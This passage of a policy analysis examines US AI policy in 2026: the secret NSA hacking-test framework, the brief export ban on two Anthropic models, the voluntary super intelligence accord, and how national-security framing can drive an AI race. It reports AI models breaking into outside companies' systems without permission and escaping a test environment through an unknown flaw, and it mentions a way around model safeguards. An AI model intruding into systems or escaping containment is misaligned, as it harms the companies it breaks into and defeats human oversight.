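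The framework was due by 1 August. On 3 August a White House official said it had been ready on time, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials went through it with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. They did not plan to publish it, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that nobody outside the process knew whether foreign governments could qualify as trusted partners. Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) quotes a post in which Chris McGuire, a China and technology specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

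CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the text was still secret. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under freedom-of-information law and reached an agreement with the government that month. But the administration then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

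Classifying the test questions makes sense, because a detailed list of what makes a model a dangerous hacker would help people who want to build one. That doesn't explain why the rules of participation have to be secret. A further problem, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), is that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. The paper recommends that federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and do not take developers' money, check the tests independently.

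Companies have cooperated to some extent. OpenAI said it would comply with the order and worked with the government before releasing GPT-5.6 in July. Google gave officials early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. Both steps came before the framework was finished, so they provide little evidence of whether the framework changed anything.

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This was the government's most forceful act that summer, and it was unrelated to the framework. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company responded by switching both models off for everyone. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports Anthropic's account that officials had learned of a way around the safeguards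 on Fable 5, which keep ordinary users from accessing Mythos's hacking abilities. Anthropic said that the method was narrow and also worked on rival models that faced no such controls.

On 30 June Anthropic announced that the department had lifted the controls, in a statement Willison (2026) reproduces. Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that the company had added more safeguards. For eighteen days the government had kept a frontier model off the market, without a new law, because it judged the safeguards inadequate. This is very close to what many advocates want a regulator to be able to do. Anthropic said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in statute, and that it had received a letter without specific details. Some observers thought the government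 was punishing the company, since the two were already in a legal fight over the Pentagon's use of its models.

### Did Mythos or the wording move the government?

The timing suggests that Mythos did more than the advocates' security arguments to change the administration's course. Trump's officials had been hearing those arguments from Beall, Clark and others since early 2025, in much the same words, and had not changed course. They began to do so within weeks of Anthropic's announcement, although the president, the advocates and their arguments were the same.

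The order's content also suggests that it was a response to Mythos more than to advocates' testimony. The June order sets up tests only for cyberattacks, the danger Mythos had just made frightening, and *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the finished framework the same way. Advocates had talked about engineered viruses and Chinese theft at least as much as hacking, so an order that followed their testimony would probably have included tests for biological weapons. Transformer credits the order's revival to Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Bessent is responsible for the financial system and Cairncross for the government's cyber defences, so both had their own reasons to worry about Mythos.

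But Anthropic, which counts catastrophic AI risk among its main concerns, chose how to present Mythos to the public, and it said the model was too dangerous to release broadly. A company with other priorities might have sold the same model to a few large customers and said very little. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus criticized Anthropic's messaging after the June ban. "If you describe your product as a munition in every press release," he wrote, governments will eventually believe it. Some of the apparent effect of the model's capabilities therefore came from how a safety-minded company described them.

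Earlier advocacy also affected what officials could do once they were alarmed. CAISI could sign agreements with three more developers in May 2026 because it had survived 2025 and its staff already knew how to test models. If Republicans had closed it, the government would have had to start from nothing or rely entirely on intelligence agencies.

By then the frame had spread on the right as far as the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials. Its paper of 15 May, *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Mahmood, 2026), rejects the "safetyism" and "doomerism" of earlier policy but asks for much of what safety advocates had been requesting: independent government testing of frontier models, better security at AI companies, stricter chip controls, and plans for an AI-enabled biological attack. It also calls for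 a way to track foreign projects that develop dangerous capabilities and "potentially disable" them, which resembles MAIM. Like an arms control proposal, it asks that adversaries prove by technical means that they are not using AI to threaten Americans.

The paper also shows how much depended on events. Mahmood opens with AI systems finding thousands of software flaws and companies withholding their best models, and concludes that such releases "are now national security events". But Mahmood also warns against thinking only about hacking, and devotes much of the argument to biological weapons and theft. Mahmood thus used the security frame to argue well beyond what Mythos had demonstrated, but the president's order, eighteen days later, did not extend that far.

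In July, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic then found three cases since April in which its own models had broken into outside companies' systems. These incidents allow a rough comparison between the government's responses to loss of control and to hacking. If alarming capabilities were enough to prompt action, the government should have acted as quickly on loss of control as it had on hacking. Instead, it finished a framework that was already nearly complete and in September agreed a voluntary accord with the companies. Members of Congress introduced several bills. *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), an opinion article on Representative Ted Lieu's website, argued in August that none had led to "real accountability" for the companies.

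Two cases are too few to prove much. Congress was also approaching an election, and House Democrats had already signalled that they did not want to give Republicans a success on AI. Still, the contrast may have a fairly simple explanation. The government already had agencies, laws and experts for hacking tools like Mythos, but no agency had clear responsibility for a failure inside an American company, such as a model breaking out of a test.

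On this evidence, AI capabilities mostly explain when the government acted and how narrowly. Wording probably mattered more for how Trump explained the change. His June order begins by praising his removal of constraints on AI companies, says that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations", and never uses the word "safety". Trump had promised not to burden the industry, and this wording allowed him to sign the order without admitting that he had changed his mind.

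### How much concerns loss of control

| Measure | Whom it bound | Advocates' part | Position in December 2026 | Danger addressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty, October 2023 | Developers of the largest models | Helped to draft the order | Revoked January 2025 | Misuse and loss of control |
| National Security Memorandum, October 2024 | Agencies | Unclear | Some of its arrangements continue | Mainly misuse, some loss of control |
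| Chip export controls | Chip sellers | Supported them alongside hawks | In force, looser in some respects | Misuse and Chinese military power |
| British institute | Nobody | Helped to bring about its founding | Active | Misuse and loss of control |
| American institute (CAISI) | Nobody | Defended it alongside industry | Active but weakened | Mainly misuse |
| Executive order, June 2026 | Agencies | Sympathisers inside the government supported it | In force, framework secret | Misuse by hackers |
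| Ban on foreign access to two Anthropic models, June 2026 | One developer | None visible | Lifted after 18 days | Misuse by hackers |

All seven measures address misuse, and three address loss of control directly. Biden's order covered models that could evade human control through deception. In his memorandum, he asked for tests of whether models could carry out harmful actions on their own. The British institute still works on loss of control but has no power over companies. Three of the seven measures bound private companies. Of those three, only the chip controls remain in force, and they affect loss of control indirectly, by limiting who can train a large model.

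Nothing in the table therefore currently requires developers to test for loss of control, report it, or stop work because of it. The companies have promised some of this under the September accord. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that they agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, but the pledges are voluntary. Binding duties on developers come mainly from state laws.

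The classified hacking tests may help AI safety a little, because a high score on the NSA's test would indicate that a model might be hard to contain. To escape from a secure test environment, an AI system needs to find weaknesses in it, as OpenAI's models did in July using a previously unknown flaw. Still, AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* concluded from leaks that the framework does not seem to address many of the core concerns about AI safety.

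The timing of the tests is a bigger problem. Under the June order, a developer offers a model to the government shortly before sharing it with outsiders. That makes sense if the danger is a criminal customer, but a model can escape months earlier, while only the developer is using it. Dave Kasten, a policy commentator who thought the 30-day review a "reasonable compromise", pointed out that Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos for about a month before the government knew it existed. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing. A bill from Nathaniel Moran, Lieu's partner on the kill switch bill, would require developers of the most advanced models to report such an incident to the Commerce Department within seven days.

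## How the same language was turned against safety rules

An official can accept everything advocates say about AI and national security and still refuse to slow AI development. In 1939 Einstein warned Roosevelt that a new kind of bomb was possible and that Germany might be working on one, and the American government eventually responded by building the bomb first. Opponents of AI regulation reasoned similarly. By September 2026 an official Defense Department account was attacking the movement that had funded many AI safety advocates.

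### Two conclusions from one premise

Suppose that a new model can find serious flaws in every major operating system. Two officials hear the news and agree that it concerns national security. One concludes that AI is dangerous, so the government should test it and restrain it. The other concludes that AI is decisive, so the United States should build the best models before anyone else does. From there they disagree about almost everything:

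| | AI is dangerous, so test and restrain it | AI is decisive, so build it first |
|---|---|---|
| Worst outcome | Somebody misuses a model, or its developer loses control of it | A rival state gets the better model |
| Does it matter who builds it? | Not much, because an American system that escapes control is as dangerous as a Chinese one | A great deal, because an American lead protects the country |
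| Effect of a delay | Developers have time to find and fix faults | Rivals have time to catch up |
| Policies | Required tests, limits on release, agreements with rivals | Fewer rules, more data centres, faster military use |

Either official could be right. A country that slows down is less likely to have an accident but more likely to be overtaken by a rival, so the choice depends on how likely and how bad each outcome is. Someone who thinks the chance of losing control of AI is close to zero has little reason to slow down.

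Advocates who play down loss of control because hawks find the idea strange end up giving hawks mainly reasons to race. A hawk can respond to Chinese theft with better security, and to terrorism with better defences, while still building AI at full speed. Loss of control is the danger that most clearly calls for slowing down at home. Advocates may not notice the problem because some policies, such as chip export controls, appeal both to people who want to slow down and to people who want to race.

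In a statement at the front of the White House's AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race* (2025), Trump wrote that breakthroughs in technologies such as AI could "reshape the global balance of power". He therefore argued that national security required the country to gain and keep "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The only threat he mentioned was competition from other countries.

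### The China argument and a reply to it

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Abiri (2025) calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice". People who accept it believe that moving a month faster always does more for national security than oversight could by reducing risk.

Abiri found both companies and officials using the argument. In March 2025, when the government was collecting advice for the Action Plan, OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Google described a "global AI competition" in which "policy decisions will determine the outcome". A month earlier, at a summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance had said that too much regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off". He also warned that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armed forces and intelligence services. AE Studio had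 found that Chinese theft was one of its most persuasive points with Republican lawmakers, but Vance could accept that point and still argue against regulation.

The argument also came close to changing the law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, a form of preemption, in which federal law blocks state rules. Supporters warned that without the ban the United States would lose the AI race to China. It did not become law, but it would have seriously damaged the advocates' cause, because states impose most of the binding duties on American developers.

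In his reply, Abiri accepts that AI raises real security problems and does not argue against competing with China. He argues that deregulation could make a country safer only if three assumptions were true.

The national security argument against safety rules assumes that a country could keep a lead it gained by moving faster. Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. If a lead lasts only months, he argues, it is a poor reason to give up safeguards permanently. A hawk might reply that pausing is most dangerous when the lead is only two percent. The figures are a good reason to doubt that deregulation brings lasting safety, but they don't show that slowing down would be safe.

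The national security argument against safety rules also assumes that rules slow innovation considerably. Abiri says that companies find well-designed rules helpful and that unclear liability holds them back more. Most of the research he draws on is about environmental regulation. He cites a 2017 review by the economists Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, who concluded that such rules generally had small effects on competitiveness and could encourage cleaner technology. This supports the claim that good rules do little harm more than it supports his stronger claim that they often speed up progress. Car makers facing emissions limits also weren't in a race that their governments thought might be decided within a few years.

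The last assumption is that a country which races without safeguards ends up more secure. Abiri tests it over three periods, borrowed from testimony that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave to the Senate in 2023:

- In the near term, he expects cyberattacks and mass-produced disinformation, which would spread more easily without disclosure and liability rules.
- In the medium term, frontier models could guide even modestly funded groups through making a pathogen more dangerous, ordering its DNA and releasing it. Screening of DNA orders and tests of the models would make this harder.
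- In the long term, countries racing to build AGI would be under pressure to deploy systems they can't control.

This part is the most useful to safety advocates because it defends regulation in the language of national security, but it works better for some rules than for others. If American suppliers screen DNA orders, they make an attack harder whichever country's model the attacker used. A rule that stops an American laboratory from building an uncontrollable AGI protects Americans only from that laboratory, and a hawk will ask what stops a Chinese laboratory from building one. If every country reasons this way, each removes its safeguards for fear of the others and all become less safe, which is the result Abiri's title describes.

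He thinks the Regulation Sacrifice persists because companies want freedom from oversight, politicians like simple stories, and the public is ready to see competition everywhere. The last explanation looks doubtful a year later. A September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), found that 55 percent of Americans thought it would be good to slow AI development.

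### "The whole thing is a hoax"

In September 2026 several prominent figures in AI called for slower development because they feared a catastrophe. Amodei was the industry's best-known advocate of slowing down, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The request was hard to dismiss as ignorance or hostility to business because it came from people who ran AI companies.

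Trump rejected it within days. "The robots will not be taking over," he told Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, on 14 September. "The whole thing is a hoax." Scribner (2026) reports in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that Trump also compared fears of AI to "Russiagate" and his own impeachments on social media. He still thought AI enormously important, but he now denied that one of its main dangers existed, rather than just arguing that winning the race mattered more.

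The Defense Department then posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary and chief technology officer, told Fox News that effective altruism and the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar and still an adviser, said that groups linked to effective altruism belonged to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" and argued that the tougher rules they wanted could handicap the United States against its competitors. Gold (2026) reported in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, published on 17 September, that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy.

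The campaign drew on some facts. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Time magazine found deep ties to effective altruism among Anthropic's early staff and funders. But neither Dario Amodei nor his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, has identified as an effective altruist. A donor's philosophy is also not evidence about whether a model can escape from a test. The slogan made it easy to treat company executives, charities and researchers as one group, though they disagree about many things.

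The attack was especially awkward for advocates of the security frame. They had tried to show that AI safety was patriotic, and now the Pentagon was describing it as un-American. More evidence about Chinese chip smuggling would not help them much, because the charge concerns their loyalty and not the size of the threat.

The White House had been divided over AI since at least May. That month, Sacks reportedly helped stop the order on frontier models, which chief of staff Susie Wiles and others then revived. The public attacks in September came from Sacks's side of the dispute but did not settle it, since Wiles kept her job and gained a role in what followed.

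In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, a commentary published on 25 September, Gold (2026) called the White House and its allies "lonely" in insisting that American AI speed up without government ground rules. Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", while even China's leader, Xi Jinping, supported rules. The China argument against safety rules is strongest if China would refuse any limits of its own. Xi's support doesn't prove that Chinese companies would obey rules, but it weakens the claim that restraint could only be one-sided.

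### Renaming AI

On 29 September Trump signed the executive order *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026) and a separate accord with technology companies.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that federal agencies must write "super intelligence", or "SI", instead of "artificial intelligence" in letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents. The new term covers whatever US law already defines as AI. Existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt, and the rest of the order applies only as far as the law allows. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had 60 days to draft a definition for Congress and advise whether it should replace the one in the statute. These provisions change terminology and do not require anyone to test a model, report an accident or make a system safer.

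Trump had proposed the name at the United Nations the week before, saying that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his Truth Social followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". About 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence", and the order mentions no other consultation.

The change in terminology makes advocates' work harder, although there is no sign that Trump intended this. Groups such as ControlAI want to ban superintelligence, which does not yet exist, but the government's almost identical term, "super intelligence", now covers software that recommends films. A member of Congress who proposes a ban may first have to explain that it would leave ordinary AI alone. Officials who promise American leadership in "super intelligence" may mean chatbots and chips rather than the systems that advocates fear.

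### What the companies agreed to

Six people signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence alongside Trump: Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia. The text takes up one page and the signatures another. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

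1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover risks involving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and companies should make sure that their models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
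4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies that signed also promised to meet regularly to agree on standards. They accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but committed to following them in the meantime.

On paper, the accord goes further than the June 2026 order, because it covers alignment as well as hacking and applies from training instead of shortly before release. Its promise about unintended hacking responds directly to recent accidents. By late September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models entered outside systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents. Trump had called fears of an AI takeover a hoax two weeks before he put his name to the accord, under which companies are asked to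 check whether their models do what they are supposed to do.

The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". The outside auditors report to a committee of the company's board, and the four layers do not include a government inspector, a penalty or a level of danger at which a company must stop. These arrangements could achieve a lot if the board is willing to act, but it could also ignore most of what it learns.

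Other news that day suggested how much depends on the executives. According to Basu, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. In its leaked prospectus for selling shares to the public, Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a danger the president had just dismissed.

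The signatories and the president's allies drew different conclusions from the accord. Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei's description leaves room for a law later, but there is less need for one if Sacks is right.

Trump's preference for this arrangement can be explained without China. In 2025, according to The Straits Times, some of the biggest personal donations to MAGA Inc., a political committee that supports him, came from people who run or fund AI companies. Brockman and his wife gave it $25 million. The donations do not show that anyone bought a policy, but they make it hard to tell whether the China argument persuaded the administration or gave it a respectable reason for doing what its supporters wanted.

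### The Super Intelligence Force

After the meeting Trump said he might set up a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools. Five days later, on 4 October, he announced the Super Intelligence Force, but did not explain whether it would replace the board or exist alongside it.

*Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (Benbrook, 2026) lists four leaders: Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence; Emil Michael from the Pentagon; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and Wiles. The Force is supposed to coordinate the government's dealings with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies. The day after the announcement, The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted that Trump had not said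 what powers it would have or outlined any specific actions or oversight.

Its membership suggests several different priorities. Three weeks earlier, Michael had described the push for AI safety as dystopian. Ferguson's agency enforces consumer protection law, so it can take legal action against companies that mislead their customers. Clayton's position connects him to the NSA, which runs the classified hacking tests. None of the leaders are from the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI and enforces the chip controls.

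### Captured, or kept alive?

One reading of these events is that opponents of regulation took over the national security framing. Advocates had wanted security officials to take charge of AI, and by October the country's most senior intelligence official was leading a task force on it. But his assignment was to keep America ahead, and one of his colleagues was a leading critic of AI safety. The Pentagon's budget and authority had attracted advocates, but it had become a source of propaganda against them.

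Hawks in Washington had used this language for years before most safety advocates did, so "captured" is misleading. OpenAI and Google also had commercial reasons to repeat the argument without the advocates' help. The more serious charge is that advocates strengthened it. When they told officials that superintelligence was close and would decide the balance of power, they also gave those officials a reason to want it first. It is hard to say how much difference this made, because AI companies were making similar claims to the same officials with far more money behind them.

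The other reading is that the frame kept a safety agenda alive under a president who had promised to get rid of it. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes the June order as completing a "full circle" in 17 months, from the end of Biden's mandatory reports to a voluntary review before release. The accord continued in this direction. The risks it names include those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemistry, which advocates had long presented as security threats, and alignment, which is much closer to their main concern.

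This reading is weakest on legal obligation. Biden's reporting duty was mandatory, but neither the June order nor the accord binds developers, so a company can legally abandon the safety practices that survived.

It is also doubtful how much the frame contributed to the survival. The accord followed months of accidents and came five weeks before the midterm elections. The September poll found that 73 percent of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society. A president facing those voters might have wanted an accord even if no advocate had mentioned national security. The frame more plausibly kept a list of dangers, and some people who knew how to test for them, inside a government that had rejected the word "safety".

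Both readings can be partly right, since advocates lost the argument over whether to slow down, but some of the checks they wanted continued as voluntary measures. The outside audits will be an early test of how well those checks work, though the accord's four layers do not require the companies to publish the auditors' findings.

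## How security language can speed up a race

Chinese officials can also hear what Americans say about AI and national security. An advocate who tells Congress that superintelligence will decide the balance of power may only want the government to test American models. But a Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the United States is close to a decisive weapon and that China should build one first. This can start race dynamics, in which each developer or state cuts precautions for fear that a rival will get ahead.

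### From a warning to a race

Critics of the security frame fear a sequence like this:

1. People in one country say that whoever builds superintelligence first will gain a decisive advantage.
2. The rival government hears this and becomes afraid.
3. It spends more on AI and hides more of what it is doing.
4. Developers in both countries have less time for precautions.
5. The first country sees the rival's spending and secrecy, and takes them as proof that it was right to be afraid.

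The last step leads back to the first, and this loop can start from a mistake. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. The United States was ahead, but the warnings helped justify a large build-up of American missiles, which gave Soviet leaders a real reason to worry.

Evidence for the first step is easy to find. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper advertisement that Alexandr Wang bought the day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025. In it, he told the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". Within two months, Wang had co-authored *Superintelligence Strategy*, which warns against an all-out race.

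There is some evidence for the second. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay by Qing Yuan (2026), *How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance*. Qing complained that "certain countries" treat everything about AI as a security matter and have repeatedly imposed export controls. Qing wrote that this has eroded trust between the great powers and held up cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment. Chinese officials have an interest in blaming Washington, so the complaint may exaggerate their alarm, but critics of the frame would expect this reaction.

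The third step is more doubtful. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) finds that neither the United States nor China yet has the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. It adds that the United States would hardly have kept loosening its rules on chip sales to China if it were determined to race.

The fourth step is hard to observe because companies rarely announce that they skipped a test to save time. A simple mathematical model explains why they might skip one.

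### The racing model

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagine *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. When μ is large, capability decides most races and a team gains little by skipping precautions.

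Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/μ. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε, which costs it ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting precautions when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

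*s* = μ/(*ne*)

If this comes to more than 1, every team chooses complete safety.

With two teams, μ = 1 and *e* = 0.5, *s* is 1 and nobody causes a disaster. If *e* rises to 1, *s* falls to 0.5 and the chance of disaster is one half. The teams' skill and the technology are the same in both cases, so the added risk comes entirely from the teams minding more about losing.

Security framing changes the enmity term. An official who hears that a Chinese lead would mean permanent subjugation will mind a Chinese success much more than one who hears that it would cost American companies some sales. The paper leaves out enmity above 1, which the Cold War slogan "better dead than red" describes.

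Advocates can also lower enmity, because *e* measures how bad a rival's success is compared with a disaster. A government that values its own success at 100 and both a rival's success and a disaster at 0 has an *e* of 1. If advocates convince it that a disaster would be far worse, at −100, a rival's success lies halfway between the best and worst outcomes, and *e* falls to 0.5. If both governments change their minds, the chance of disaster in the two-team example falls from one half to zero, even though neither likes the other any better. These values are only an illustration, but they show why it matters whether an advocate warns about China, which raises *e*, or about loss of control, which lowers it.

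Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that knowing more makes a race more dangerous. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams with μ = 1:

| What the teams know | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own | 56% | 67% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by taking risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners. Security framing can make this worse by bringing in intelligence agencies, whose job is to find out how capable rivals are. MAIM in particular depends on such spying.

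Moving to national projects doesn't always reduce safety in the model. In the case where nobody knows anything, safety depends only on the number of competitors (*n*) multiplied by their enmity (*e*). Five companies with an enmity of 0.5 would choose a safety level of 0.4. If they merged into two national projects with twice the enmity, the level would rise to 0.5. Aschenbrenner could fairly argue that The Project would replace several reckless competitors with one.

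The model assumes that every team knows how dangerous it is to cut precautions. A government that thinks loss of control is a hoax will see no danger in cutting them, however friendly it is towards its rival. The model also treats safety only as a source of delay, although some precautions make a product more reliable and easier to sell. It is more useful for explaining the direction of enmity's effect on safety than for estimating the size of that effect.

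### Predictions that come true because people believe them

Leicht argues that people who predict the securitization of AI help to bring it about. He uses the word more loosely than the political scientists do, to mean any shift of decisions about AI from civilian and commercial hands to the national security establishment. In March 2025, he saw little sign of such a shift. Nothing suggested that the Pentagon had hired leading researchers or was buying chips on a huge scale. Trump had just presented Stargate, a plan for $500 billion of private investment in computing power for OpenAI, almost entirely in civilian terms. Even so, many writers on AI policy treated a security takeover as certain.

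Leicht thought some of the influential people predicting securitization had reasons to want it. A developer with close ties to the government is harder for newcomers to displace, and a defence supplier can live off its contracts for years. Safety advocates needed an argument that Republicans would accept. Others rewrote their proposals to fit the prediction, and each rewritten proposal made it look more credible. Leicht worried that people had stopped asking whether securitization was a good idea and were only asking how to do it well.

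One danger he lists is that competition would move "from commercial to military". In 2025 he thought the contest between China and the United States could still resemble Huawei competing with Apple more than two fighter jet makers competing with each other. Companies that lose a market can try again with the next product, so they have less reason to gamble than states that expect to lose their security. He also thought the change would be nearly impossible to undo, because information stays classified and the Pentagon does not willingly give up a budget item.

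By late 2026 the NSA was testing models and the Director of National Intelligence was leading a task force on AI. The security framing could have helped bring this about, or it could have been an accurate forecast. Leicht admits that he may have been wrong about how much AI matters to security. The order of events suggests he partly was, since American officials changed course after Mythos rather than after the essays of 2024 and 2025. His argument better describes advocates and think tanks, who changed their proposals before there was a model that justified the change.

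### Threats to a nation and threats to everyone

Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations, studied why states often fail to act against dangers to humanity. His dissertation abstract, reproduced in the memorial post *Nathan A Sears 1987 2023*, covers atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014. He argues that two accounts of a threat compete for the attention of the great powers: that the technology endangers humanity and states should restrain it together, or that the danger is a rival having it. When the second account prevails, leaders come to fear "the Other" more than the technology.

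Atomic energy is the clearest failure. In 1946 the United States proposed putting it under international control through the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union would not give up its own bomb project while the Americans kept their weapons, and both countries built enormous arsenals. Efforts to control biological weapons went better, and the great powers agreed to ban them. Sears's wider list of partial successes includes the repair of the ozone layer.

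A critic of *Situational Awareness* used these cases to argue that Aschenbrenner had chosen the framing with the worse record. By the critic's count, "national security" appears in the text 31 times and "humanity" six times. "Existential" appears seven times, three of them about a race with China and only one clearly about AI as a danger to humanity. The critic also doubted that the United States would use its lead to work on safety, as Aschenbrenner hoped. A government that had mobilised the country for a race would have to stop treating AI as a race just when it was winning. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent because it continued after the Americans learned that Germany had no bomb.

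Sears's cases show that rivalry can defeat cooperation, but they are weaker evidence that different wording would have saved it. Biological weapons were of limited use to countries that already had nuclear ones, so leaders could describe them as a threat to everyone without giving up much. The framing may have been a result of these low stakes rather than the reason for the treaty. The treaty was also less successful than it looks, because the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme. Sears gives weight to three factors. Advocates can do little about two of them, the stability of the balance of power and the interests of powerful groups at home, but their wording might affect the third, which is what political leaders believe about the threat.

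If superintelligence looks like a decisive weapon, governments may treat it as they treated the atomic bomb, whatever advocates call it. But the Baruch Plan failed partly because one side already had the bomb. Nobody has built superintelligence yet, so an agreement on it would not face that obstacle today.

### Three ways to lose a race

Rendall and his co-authors describe the dangers of an all-out race. The first is that the United States might lose. At most one side can win, and a country that starts a race because it is ahead may not stay ahead.

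The second is war. Governments can count an enemy's aircraft and missiles but not its AI, and tests of what AI can do are often unreliable. Two countries might therefore each expect to win a war and be willing to fight it. Either might also fear that the other's AI was about to defeat its nuclear deterrent, and even a mistaken fear could make leaders quicker to fire in a crisis. A country that was falling behind might hand launch decisions to a machine, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a partial precedent. Taiwan makes these dangers worse because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it as its territory.

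Rendall and colleagues do not think a preventive war over AI is likely soon, because both countries have nuclear weapons and politicians tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. The second reason is a problem for advocates, who are trying to change politicians' minds. A president convinced that superintelligence would decide the balance of power would take loss of control more seriously, but would also have a stronger reason to bomb a data centre.

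The third danger, loss of control, is the only one that past arms races did not have. A race leaves researchers less time to learn how to keep AI systems under control, and draws money and people away from that work. It also makes joint research with the other side much harder. The most reckless competitor may set the level of risk for everyone, because one uncontrolled superintelligence is enough to cause a catastrophe.

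Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues fear that Washington, which claims to be in a race already, could provoke one.

They would rather have the United States give away what it learns about controlling AI. During the Cold War, it told the Soviet Union about the locks that prevent unauthorised people from firing a nuclear weapon, because an accidental Soviet launch would have killed Americans too. A government can do this alone, without a treaty or inspectors. But unlike those locks, which didn't make warheads more powerful, a method that makes an AI system follow instructions better may also make it a better product or weapon, so a hawk would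 want to know which methods would be shared.

### Would there be a race anyway?

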